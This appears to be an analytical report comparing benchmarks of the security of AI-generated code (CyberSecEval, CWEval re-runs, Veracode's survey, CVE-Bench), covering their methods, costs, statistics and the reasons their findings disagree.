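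The work recorded for January and February 2026 consists mostly of routine updates to software that PurpleLlama depends on. Meta's GitHub page listed the repository as last updated on 18 March 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has changed anything since or has replied to its critics. Removing invalid prompts may have answered some complaints, but none of the recorded changes adds a test of whether the code works.

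### Results from outside Meta

In April 2026 the shared collection Inspect Evals published results for five models, the newest from March 2026, on its version of *CyberSecEval 4*, which adapts Meta's suite to the collection's own harness. The maintainers used 45 of the 1,916 prompts in each test to save money. They had estimated that a single full run of the suite would cost between $29 for GPT-5 mini and $213 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

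| Model | Instruct, passed | Autocomplete, passed | Instruct, BLEU | Autocomplete, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 12.3 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.8% | 66.7% | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 66.7% | 9.1 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.1% | 55.6% | 13.4 | 31.7 |

The average pass rate is about 60%, compared with 70% for the seven models of 2023. This drop does not show that models have become less secure, because the detector has changed and, with 45 prompts, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Inspect Evals presents the figures as a check that its adaptation runs properly and does not compare them with Meta's.

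The BLEU pattern from 2023 appears again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the original insecure code most closely in both tests and had the lowest pass rates. GPT-5 mini matched it least and had the highest pass rates, tying with GPT-5.4 mini in the autocomplete test.

Most of the other outside results come from researchers testing a model or training method of their own. *PurpCode* (2025) compares its 32-billion-parameter model with models from leading AI companies on the instruct prompts, but replaces Meta's detector with Amazon's CodeGuru on the grounds that pattern matching can be inaccurate. Secure-code rates in that comparison range from 64.5% to 80.8%. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) keeps Meta's detector to check that CyberPal 2.0, a family of models trained for security work, has not learned to write insecure code. It finds pass rates close to those of comparable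 general models. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses the instruct tests alongside CWEval to evaluate a training method.

The November 2025 study that uses the *Instruct Prime* prompts tested five open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, which were already at least a year old. According to QCRI's *CyberSecEval 3* page, the testing service aiXamine offers the insecure-code tests from version 3 with CodeShield as the judge.

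These groups all use the name CyberSecEval, but with different prompts, different detectors or both. So although outsiders do run CyberSecEval on newer models, their scores taken together don't show whether models are improving over time.

### Meta as owner

Meta could put far more people on the benchmark than most university groups can. The 2023 paper has 21 authors and thanks further colleagues for helping to find material for the detector's rules. The CWEval paper has five, who explain that a shortage of people limited their benchmark to 119 tasks. Meta's developers have also done small jobs that keep the harness working with new models but rarely lead to a publication. According to Exceeds AI, for example, they added support for GPT-5 mini in August 2025 and fixed a problem with the names of Gemini models in January 2026.

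The company also decides what its staff work on. Three versions extended the suite to new risks, but the insecure-code test still has no functional tests, and its critics had to make their own corrections. Some built replacements instead, such as *SeCodePLT* (2024), which has more than 5,900 samples and claims better data than existing benchmarks. Meta can also stop maintaining the suite altogether. By March 2026 it had archived its repositories for Llama 3 and Code Llama, which closes them to further changes, though PurpleLlama was still open. PurpleLlama's MIT licence allows anyone to copy and continue the benchmark, but another group would have to find staff to maintain it.

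Meta has a conflict of interest because it tests its own models with the benchmark. It published version 2 on the day it launched Llama 3, and applied versions 3 and 4 to its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models. There is no sign that it skewed the results. The first paper reported that Meta's own coding model failed a quarter of the tests, and Peng and colleagues were able to find faults without Meta's help because the prompts and rules are public.

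Meta offers CodeShield to developers as a filter for insecure code and also uses it to score the benchmark. If a developer puts a model behind the filter and then runs the test, the filter removes the answers that the benchmark would fail. The pass rate would approach 100%, even if the model still wrote every kind of insecure code for which CodeShield has no rule. An independent detector, such as the one *PurpCode* used, would catch some of what CodeShield misses.

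## CWEval: one test applied to successive generations of models

Peng and colleagues published CWEval, their alternative to CyberSecEval, in January 2025. In 2026 one group ran it on 12 models and another on 32, and both tested older and newer versions within model families. Neither group changed the prompts, and the tests stayed the same apart from three small fixes, so the two groups' scores are easier to compare than those from the 2021 Copilot scenarios.

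### The tasks and their two tests

CWEval's 119 tasks cover 31 CWE weaknesses. The core set has 25 tasks in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go, and another 11 tasks in C concern memory errors. The model receives a partial source file containing the imports it may use, the function's signature and a comment describing what the function should do. It then writes the function body, and the same program is tested for both functionality and security. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) point out that most studies of secure code generation measure the two on different datasets.

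*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which compares the security tests of several benchmarks, describes CWEval's JavaScript test for path traversal. The test creates real files, runs the model's program and checks the content it returns. The insecure reference solution serves as a control.

Peng and colleagues call the benchmark an initial proof of concept, say they are still developing it and ask users to report faults. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded two open issues and a change to the repository on 22 November 2025, ten months after publication. The task set does not seem to have grown, since a study from October 2026 still used 119 tasks.

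### Measuring the gap between working and secure code

Both re-runs use two scores from the original benchmark. The first, func@*k*, is the estimated chance that at least one of *k* programs passes the functional test, averaged over all tasks. The second, func-sec@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes both tests. The functionality-security gap is the difference:

gap(*k*) = func@*k* − func-sec@*k*

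Suppose a benchmark has two tasks and a model writes ten programs for each. In the first task, eight programs work and three of those are also secure. In the second, all ten work and none is secure.

| Attempts | func@*k* | func-sec@*k* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.90 | (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15 | 0.75 |
| *k* = 10 | (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.00 | (1.0 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the gap is the share of programs that work but are insecure, which is 15 out of 20 in this example. With ten attempts, the first task no longer adds to the gap, because at least one of its ten programs is secure. A gap at high *k* therefore comes from tasks that the model can solve but almost never solves securely.

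The gap can mislead on its own because it also shrinks when code stops working. Patir and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to criticise and improve its own answers to the CWEval tasks. The gap fell from 24.4 points to 2.6, but mostly because the share of working programs fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. The share of programs that were both working and secure also fell, from 60.5% to 57.1%. Both re-runs therefore also report the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are insecure.

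### The first re-run: GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) tested four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. The models wrote ten programs per task, 14,280 in total, and the researchers tested them in the container supplied with CWEval. They switched off reasoning in GPT-5.2, the newest GPT model in the study, to make its score comparable with those of its predecessors.

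The table gives the results with ten attempts for the newest version in each family. The last column gives the paper's regression estimate of how much the gap has changed since the family's oldest version.

| Newest version | func-sec@10 | Gap at *k* = 10 | Change in the gap since the oldest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 10.0 points | −21.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 17.7 points | −12.9 points |
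| Llama 4 Scout | about 64% | 25.2 points | −1.9 points (not significant) |

Cannavale and colleagues conclude that the proprietary models have narrowed the gap only marginally, citing a change of about 5 points. But that is roughly the size of the first step in each family, such as from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. Over the whole GPT series, the gap at one attempt fell from 0.360 to 0.144, a drop of 60%, so "not safer" describes the result poorly.

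The finding for Llama fits the title better, though the choice of models may have contributed to it. According to the dates in the paper, the Llama versions span nine months and the GPT versions span 20. The last Llama model is also a different size from the three before it. Cannavale and colleagues chose Scout because their hardware could not run the largest Llama 4 model and another variant was unavailable. The shorter period can't fully explain the finding, since Claude Sonnet improved significantly within 11 months.

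### The second re-run: 32 models from seven families

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published a larger study of two proprietary model families, from Google and OpenAI, and five open-weight ones, from Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. They left out Claude and Llama because the earlier study had covered them. The new study tests 32 models: three successive flagships from each family, which it calls stages, and 11 compact models, which are smaller or cheaper versions of those flagships. Each model generated 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs.

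To test whether a family's gap had changed, they calculated the gap separately for each task and fitted a regression:

gap = *α* + *β*₂ × (stage 2) + *β*₃ × (stage 3)

Each bracket equals 1 for a model from that stage and 0 otherwise, so *α* is the average gap at the first stage and *β*₃ is the difference between the newest stage and the first. Because every stage has the same tasks, *β*₃ is simply one average minus the other. The regression also estimates how much that difference might depend on the particular tasks in the benchmark. For this estimate, it clusters the three results for each task, because successive versions often fail the same tasks, and three related results carry less information than three independent ones.

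Clustering also makes the 380,800 programs weaker evidence than they seem, because a family's result still depends on 119 tasks, however many programs each model writes for them.

### What had to change to run the old test

Santos de Moura and colleagues raised the output limit from 2,048 tokens to 65,536 for most models, and to 32,768 for two Qwen models that could not fit more. They also adapted the software that requests the programs so that it could use the providers' cheaper batch service.

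The study reuses results from CWEval's original experiment for four of the oldest models. It could not re-run Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash because Google no longer offers them, and the other two are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Peng and colleagues had kept the data and supplied it. Without those records, the Google series would have had to start with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The reused results account for 47,600 programs, and the other 333,200 are new.

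The study describes its three test fixes only as minor, without saying which tests they concern or whether the old programs were retested with the corrected versions. If each fix affects one task and the old scores come from the uncorrected tests, a comparison between stages could shift by at most 3/119, or 2.5 percentage points. That is too small to matter for the largest changes in the study, but it could matter for the small ones.

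The next group to use CWEval may have to find the same three faults again. Santos de Moura and colleagues list a replication package among their contributions, but in their data statement they offer the data only "upon reasonable request". Cannavale and colleagues put their programs, logs and scripts in a public archive.

### The cost of the re-run

Santos de Moura and colleagues budgeted 600 dollars for the eight proprietary models they ran themselves. Each model wrote 11,900 programs, so the 95,200 programs cost at most 0.63 cents each on average. The budget averaged 75 dollars per model, or 75 cents for one attempt at every task. Costs differed between models, since flagships usually cost more than compact ones and reasoning adds to the bill. The 75-dollar average falls within the range that Inspect Evals estimated for one model's full run of CyberSecEval 4.

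The 20 open-weight models wrote another 238,000 programs on a computing cluster at Ruhr University Bochum. Each model ran as one job on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The study does not report how long the jobs took. If each took five hours, a figure assumed here for illustration, the 20 jobs would use 800 GPU-hours and cost 2,400 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour. The German Research Foundation subsidises the cluster, so a group without such access might well pay more for the open-weight models than for the proprietary ones. Neither cost includes the researchers' time for adapting the software, fixing tests and reading samples of the code.

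A smaller re-run could answer some of the same questions. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which tests a method of warning models about the risks in a task, saved money by using ten programs per task instead of CWEval's default of 20. Ten programs per task would have cut the budget for the eight proprietary models from 600 dollars to about 60.

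Generating only ten programs per task would make one-attempt scores less precise, by an amount that depends on the model family. Google's published result implies a standard error of about 3.9 points for the change between its first and newest flagships. This would rise to at most 4.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. For Z.ai, the error would rise from about 2.0 points to at most 2.8, which could make its improvement statistically insignificant. Scores for 50 attempts would still need at least 50 programs per task.

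### How the gap changed

Among the newest flagships, the gap at one attempt ranges from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the change in each family's gap since its first flagship, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Family | First and newest flagship | Months between them | Middle stage, *k* = 1 | Newest stage, *k* = 1 | Newest stage, *k* = 50 |
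|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −20.5* | −17.5* | −14.8* |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −6.5* | −2.7 | −10.7* |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | 16 | −1.1 | −9.4* | −16.0* |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | 11 | −1.4 | −4.6* | −7.7* |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 10 | +0.5 | −5.0* | −3.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | +0.5 | −3.7* | not significant |
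| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | 5 | +1.0 | −5.6* | −8.5* |

OpenAI narrowed its gap most at one attempt, but it had made all of that improvement by GPT-5 in August 2025. The next flagship in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a slightly wider gap than GPT-5.

Google's gap at one attempt narrowed by only 2.7 points, close to what the test fixes alone could produce. Yet Google made the largest gain of any family in code that both works and is secure. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were also secure rose by about as much, from roughly 38% to 66%. The insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%, so a developer who switched to the newer model got safer code.

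Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that every family narrowed its gap significantly for at least one of the two attempt counts. This criterion is lenient because each family has two chances to pass. A strict correction for the 14 comparisons at the newest stage would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0036. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax would still pass, while Google, Qwen and Moonshot would not.

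The table covers five months for MiniMax and 26 for OpenAI, so the size of a change is a poor measure of how fast a developer is improving.

Newer models also reason more often. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, reasons before it answers. This could account for some of the progress but is unlikely to explain most of it. Cannavale and colleagues found a gap of 0.144 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, close to the 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning on. DeepSeek also improved, although none of its three flagships reasoned in the tests.

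Compact models usually matched their flagships or did worse. The gap differed significantly between the two tiers in nine of 22 comparisons, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight. The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap at one attempt than Gemini 3.1 Pro but came out six months later.

### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

Almost every model in both studies still writes code with two weaknesses, log injection and HTTP response splitting. In log injection, a program writes a visitor's text to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker add a forged entry. HTTP response splitting is a similar mistake with the headers a web server sends. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same failure to remove line breaks across model families. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since it avoided response splitting in more than half of its working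 programs.

Other weaknesses have become rarer only in some model families. The newest OpenAI flagship no longer writes code vulnerable to cross-site scripting in these tasks, and DeepSeek and MiniMax now do so much less often. Qwen still fails nearly every time, and Moonshot has got worse. On path traversal, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved greatly, but the newest model in every other family still fails in at least half of its working programs.

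Some newer models make mistakes that their predecessors avoided. One task asks for a function that searches a text for a pattern. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The newest ones treat the pattern as a regular expression, a notation for describing text. This makes the function more flexible but also vulnerable, because some regular expressions take so long to evaluate that an attacker can use them to stall the program.

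Gemini 3.1 Pro also brought back integer overflow and running outside input as code, two weaknesses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model, writes less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the study examines closely. An average over all tasks can hide such changes, so a developer who upgrades because the overall gap has narrowed may still get less secure code for a particular job.

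These findings depend on very few tasks, since several weaknesses have only one or two. In Cannavale and colleagues' study, the failure rate for reading beyond the end of a program's data rose from zero in GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute the increase to the more elaborate C and C++ code that newer models write. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that OpenAI's newest models did worse on this weakness than earlier ones. But both groups ran the same tests, so a faulty test would have distorted both results. Writing several new tasks for the same weakness would be a better check than running the old ones a third time.

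The prompts also influence which weaknesses appear. In Python, 80% of working programs that load YAML data are insecure, compared with none in JavaScript. The Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, and most programs use it, while the JavaScript loader is safe by default. In C and C++, the prompt for unpacking an archive includes an example without a path check, and the models copy it. C has the highest rate of insecure code for 27 of the 32 models, but part of the difference between languages may come from examples like this one.

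A library can also prevent security flaws. Programs that verify a signed login token should accept only one specified signing algorithm. Among working programs, 73% in Go and 71% in C fail to do this, compared with only 4% in Python, whose library does not decode a token unless the programmer names the algorithm.

### Where the larger study confirms the smaller one and where it corrects it

The two studies agree most closely on OpenAI's models. They share no exact model version, but each tested a version of GPT-4o, and the gaps at one attempt are about 0.31 and 0.30. This suggests that the differences in software and sample size had little effect. Both studies find that later models improved greatly but that no model family has closed the gap.

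The two studies disagree about open-weight models. Cannavale and colleagues tested only one open-weight family, Llama, and concluded that open-weight models were stagnating. In the larger study, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax clearly narrowed their gaps, and the newest DeepSeek flagship improved more than Google's with both one attempt and 50. The proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro has a gap of 0.28, close to Llama 4 Scout's 0.296. Careless signature checking was the only weakness that improved in all proprietary families without a comparable gain in the open-weight ones.

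This corrects the general claim about open-weight models but does not affect the finding about Llama, because Santos de Moura and colleagues ran no Llama models. They suspect that the Llama results hide a temporary setback, since Llama's security fell at version 3.3 and then recovered. Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot show a similar dip at the middle stage with 50 attempts.

The larger study also found that in all seven families, the newest flagship more often writes code that both works and is secure than the first one did. This revises the idea that models are becoming smarter but not safer. In contrast, *ASSESSING THE SECURITY OF USING LLMS FOR CODING* (2026), from Veracode's repeated survey, reports that the failure rate "hasn't moved".

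The studies also differ on programming languages. Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap developed similarly in all five languages and concluded that language was not a major factor. Santos de Moura and colleagues agree about the overall trend, but the figures for signatures and YAML show large differences between weaknesses that are not visible in the average.

### Contamination

CWEval's tasks and secure reference solutions have been public since early 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. This could explain some of the improvement, though both groups correctly argue that it can't explain the weaknesses that persist.

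OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek are the only families whose first flagship is older than the CWEval paper, and they improved most with 50 attempts. They gained 10.7 to 16.0 points, while no other family gained more than 8.5. The later models may have learned the answers, but ordinary progress could also explain the larger gains, because these three families cover the longest periods.

New tasks on the same weaknesses could distinguish between the two explanations. If GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-4o on the old tasks but not on the new ones, contamination would be the likely cause. The test would have to use models that are still available, which already rules out the two Gemini 1.5 models.

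### Partial runs and coding agents

Other researchers use CWEval to test a method on a few current models, often with only part of the benchmark. *RESCUE* (2025), which gives models security advice retrieved from a database, used only the tasks in Python, C and C++ because its database covers only those languages. Patir and colleagues used all 119 tasks but asked for only one program per task. These scores cannot be added to the series from the two longitudinal studies because the tasks and the number of programs differ.

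Patir and colleagues tested how the prompt and the tools around a model affect its results, which both longitudinal studies left out. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's programs that both worked and were secure from 60.5% to 72.3%. When the same model worked inside OpenAI's Codex agent, with access to files and a command line, the share reached 91.6%. This 31-point gain over the original 60.5% is larger than any model family's gain between its first and newest flagship in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, although it comes from one model with one attempt per task.

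The gaps in the two longitudinal studies therefore describe models that receive a plain request and have no tools, whereas many developers now work with agents. Re-running CWEval on agents adds the agent software, which also changes between versions. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to study successive versions of coding agents next, keeping the underlying model fixed to measure the software's effect separately.

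## Veracode's repeated survey, and why repeated measurements disagree

Veracode, a US company that sells code-scanning tools, has run the same security test on successive sets of models since July 2025. It reported an average pass rate of 55% in the first edition and 56% in July 2026, and concluded that security has stalled. But Santos de Moura and colleagues, using CWEval, found that every model family now writes more code that both works and is secure. The two projects tested some of the same models, so part of the disagreement must come from the tests.

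### The 80 tasks and the scanner

Veracode tests code in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python for four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and the use of broken or risky cryptography. It has five tasks for each combination of weakness and language. Each task is a single function in which a comment replaces part of the code. Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), which reprints the first edition, gives an example in which the model has to write a database query that fetches a user's record by ID. A query with a placeholder for the ID is safe, but one that pastes the ID into the query text lets an attacker add commands.

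The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode compiles the answer if necessary and runs its own static scanner on it. The answer passes if the scanner doesn't find the weakness. Veracode doesn't scan answers that fail to compile, and it doesn't test whether the scanned answers do what the comment asks.

Veracode chose these weaknesses partly because its scanner is very accurate on them, so it does not have to review results by hand. Veracode gives no error rates for the scanner, whereas Meta published precision and recall for its detector. Veracode does disclose that the scanner is neither flow-sensitive nor path-sensitive, which means it ignores the order of statements and does not distinguish between the branches a program can take.

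### Four editions and their averages

| Edition | Models | Average pass rate | Highest score named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | More than 100 | 55% | None |
| October 2025 | 20, released April to September 2025 | 56.6% (calculated from the listed scores) | GPT-5 mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | Includes GPT-5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 and 4.6 | 55% | None among the new models |
| Summer 2026 | 11 | 56.3% | GPT-5.5, 68% |

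Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) presents the 56.3% as an average over all models, but it is exactly the average of the 11 newest. The same is true of the 99.9% of answers with correct syntax, which can't be an average over the whole series because syntax rates were only about 50% in 2023, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

It is less clear which models the original 55% covers. The first edition's averages for the four languages run from 28.5% for Java to 61.7% for Python. Since every language has 20 tasks, we would expect the mean of these averages to match the overall 55%, but it is about 51%. Leaving out programs that don't compile could explain some of the difference, but Veracode doesn't discuss it. If 51% is the better figure for the first 100 models, newer models do about five points better and the series is not quite flat. The total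 number of models is also uncertain, since Veracode counted over 150 in spring and over 100 in summer.

The averages also hide differences between developers. In October 2025 the ten OpenAI models averaged 61% and the ten from other companies 52%. GPT-5.5 scored four points lower in 2026 than GPT-5 mini had the year before, but that is only about three tasks out of 80.

### What outsiders can check

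Veracode describes its design clearly enough for another group to write 80 similar tasks and attempt a replication. But other groups can't reproduce the original results from the reports, which print only one task and omit the models' answers and the scanner's version and rules. Veracode lists individual scores for the 31 models in the October and summer editions, but shows the first 100 or so models only as points on charts.

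A reader therefore can't tell whether the scanner changed between editions or, if it did, whether Veracode rescanned the old answers. Keeping the tasks private does make contamination less likely than with CWEval.

### Veracode's commercial interest

New models give Veracode something new to report every few months, and finding that they still write insecure code helps it sell scanners. In spring, Veracode recommended mandatory static scanning. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the summer edition, recommends two of the company's products by name and invites readers to its stand at the Black Hat security conference a week later. Repeating the survey probably also costs little, since Veracode already has the tasks and the scanner.

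There is no sign that Veracode invents or suppresses results. When two GPT-5 models set records, Veracode (2025) announced "a breakthrough in secure AI-generated code". Its commercial interest is more likely to affect how it designs the test and presents the results. Veracode tests for weaknesses that suit its scanner, and it stresses the unchanged average in its headline even though four of the 11 newest models scored above 60%. An independent check of the scanner's results would remove much of the doubt.

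### Three answers to the same question

| | Veracode | Copilot scenarios, 2025 re-run | CWEval, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has code become safer? | Almost no change | Little change in open-weight models | More working, secure code in every family |
| Tasks | 80 | 17 | 119 |
| Weaknesses | 4 | 8 | 31 |
| Languages | Java, JavaScript, C#, Python | Python | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python |
| Oracle | Veracode's scanner | CodeQL | Functional and attack tests |
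| Code that compiles but doesn't work | Can pass | Can pass | Fails |
| Comparison | Averages of different sets of models | Models from different families | Successive models within families |

Qwen3-Coder 30B appears in all three. It wrote insecure code in 50% of Veracode's tasks, but in only 18% of its valid completions when Vallez and colleagues tested it on the Copilot scenarios. A vulnerability rate from one test therefore can't be the baseline for a trend measured with another.

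Timing can explain much of the disagreement between the 2025 re-run and the CWEval study. The newest model that Vallez and colleagues tested came out in July 2025. In the CWEval study, no open-weight family had significantly narrowed the gap between functionality and security by its middle stage, measured at one attempt. All the significant improvements came with flagships released from February 2026 onwards. Open-weight models could therefore have changed little up to 2025 and improved afterwards.

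This doesn't explain Veracode's result, because its summer edition includes open-weight models from 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

### Changing sets of models

Each edition of Veracode's survey averages a different group of models. If an edition includes more small models than the previous one, or fewer from OpenAI, the average can stay flat even if every model family improves.

But the disagreement remains when the models are the same. Veracode scored Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap on CWEval narrowed by 12.9 points between those two versions, with ten attempts per task. The number of attempts may account for some of the disagreement, since Veracode doesn't report giving models more than one.

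The two tests agree more closely on OpenAI's models. Both show a clear improvement with GPT-5 and no further gain in the newest model tested. They disagree on GPT-5.2, which Veracode found no better than GPT-4.1, within the margin of error, but which had a much narrower gap on CWEval than OpenAI's older models. Veracode doesn't state whether GPT-5.2 was allowed to reason before answering. Cannavale and colleagues had switched reasoning off, so a lack of reasoning in Veracode's test would not by itself explain the difference.

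### Two weaknesses that hold the average down

Across Veracode's whole series, models pass 87% of cryptography tasks and 83% of SQL injection tasks, but only 15% of cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of log injection tasks. A model that solved every cryptography and SQL injection task but stayed at the average on the other two would score (100 + 100 + 15 + 12) / 4, or about 57%. Most models already score close to that, so the overall score can hardly rise unless they improve on cross-site scripting or log injection.

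Log injection persists on CWEval too, but that benchmark covers many weaknesses that Veracode leaves out, and some of those have become rarer. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses, fell in every family, and Santos de Moura and colleagues name it as the clearest improvement.

Veracode attributes failures on its cross-site scripting and log injection tasks to an architectural limitation that more training data won't solve. Its own results weaken that claim. GPT-5.5 scored 68% overall, so even if it solved all 40 of the easier tasks, it must have passed at least about 36% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks. On CWEval, OpenAI's newest flagship no longer writes code open to cross-site scripting.

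The tasks themselves may be part of the difficulty. Veracode concedes that a model sees only one function and cannot know which variables contain outside data. Leaving a variable unsanitized may therefore be a reasonable guess, but it still counts as a failure if the scanner flags it.

The choice of tasks also affects how secure a model appears in tests that require working code. According to SecurityBrief US, Ilya Kabanov gave four models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks in a study funded by the application security company Checkmarx. Between 24% and 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four models, reached 66% on CWEval.

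### Broken code that counts as secure

Veracode's scanner can pass programs that compile but do nothing useful. If older models wrote more of these than newer models do, the pass rate could stay flat while the share of useful, secure programs rose.

The CWEval results for Google's models show how large this effect could be. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 38% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If every program that failed the functional test counted as secure, the older model would gain the 31% of its programs that didn't work and reach 69%, while the newer one would gain 6% and reach 72%. The improvement would shrink from 28 points to three. This is the extreme case, because a scanner would flag some of the broken programs.

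Veracode checked "a small subset" of the answers by hand and found that secure but broken code was extremely rare. It does not state which models the subset came from, which matters because the effect depends mostly on the older models. The developers of the coding model StarCoder had the same problem when they ran 40 of the Copilot scenarios. In *StarCoder* (2023), they suspected that a rival model's slightly lower rate of insecure code might reflect its lower rate of valid completions.

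### Scanners and attack tests

Static analysis can give a badly wrong estimate of how much generated code is vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite results for Copilot from SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples, and manual inspection found it in 74%.

As with Meta's detector, the scanner distorts the trend mainly if it makes different mistakes on newer programs. Suppose newer models more often write code that rejects any name containing a line break instead of logging it. A scanner that ignores branches may still flag this safe code because accepted names reach the log unchanged, though the code would pass an attack test. Neither Veracode nor the two CWEval studies report running a scanner and attack tests on the same programs, so this explanation remains untested.

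### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment should run the same models on all three tests. Taking the first available flagship and the newest one from each of six families would give 12 models. Some families should be open-weight so that other groups can repeat the work later. The three tests have 216 tasks in total, so ten attempts at each would produce 2,160 programs per model. If each program cost no more than the CWEval study budgeted, testing a proprietary model would cost about 14 dollars.

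Every program would then go through Veracode's scanner, one fixed version of CodeQL, a functional test and an attack test. CWEval already has both kinds of test, but someone would have to write them for the other 97 tasks. Veracode considers functional tests for tasks such as SQL queries very difficult to design, but a small database with known users would be enough for its example task. The functional test would request user 3 and check the record. The attack test would enter "3 OR 1=1" and similar text and check whether the program returned other users' records.

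| Possible reason for the disagreement | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing sets of models | Averages over each edition's models, against changes within families | Only the changes within families show a gain |
| Choice of weaknesses | Veracode's four weaknesses, against the rest, with the same oracle | The rest improve more |
| Broken code | Scanner results with and without programs that fail the functional test | The gain grows when the broken programs count as failures |
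| Static oracle | Scanner and attack test on the same working programs | The attack test shows a larger gain |
| Missing context | Veracode's tasks with and without a sentence stating that the data comes from a visitor | Newer models gain more from the sentence than older ones |
| Contamination | Private and public tasks on the same weakness in the same language | Newer models gain only on the public tasks |

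The first comparison also needs the full list of models in each Veracode edition. The explanations can overlap, so the analysis should score the programs under every combination of oracle, set of weaknesses and treatment of broken code. Cross-site scripting in Python appears in all three tests and would be a good place to start.

Veracode would have to take part, but it could keep its scanner's rules private. It could scan programs that another group had generated and return the results. It could also let a third party hold the 80 tasks, which would keep them out of training data.

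Two parts of the experiment need no new programs. CWEval records functional and security verdicts separately, so Santos de Moura and colleagues could recalculate their trends, counting broken code as secure if it resists the attack. Anyone could run CodeQL on the programs that Cannavale and colleagues have publicly archived. If CodeQL showed no improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 on the same programs where the attack tests showed one, static analysis would be a likely reason for Veracode's flat result.

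## CVE-Bench: scoring errors corrected by the benchmark's own authors

CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can attack vulnerable web applications. Its faults were much larger than those in CWEval, where the second group to re-run the benchmark made only three minor fixes to the tests. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign lab that released CVE-Bench in March 2025 described its faults within four months, corrected the scoring in version 2.0, and changed it again in version 2.1, in January 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a score on the uncorrected version 1.0.

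### Forty vulnerabilities and eight goals

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 vulnerabilities from CVE records published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. All are in free, open-source web applications and have a severity of at least 9.0 out of 10. The researchers left out vulnerabilities that affect only one platform, such as Windows, and any they could not reproduce. Eleven of the 40 are in the publishing system WordPress or its plugins. The others affect software such as online shops, a mail server, accounting software and tools for running AI models.

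Each CVE-Bench task runs an isolated copy of the real application in containers. The authors wrote a reference exploit for every task, a working attack that proves the vulnerability is present. Setting up one application and its exploit typically took them 5 to 24 hours, or 200 to 960 hours for the whole benchmark.

An agent passes if it achieves any one of eight goals:

- make the site unavailable
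- read files on the server
- create a file on the server
- change the database
- read a secret table in the database
- log in as the administrator
- raise an ordinary user's privileges
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address

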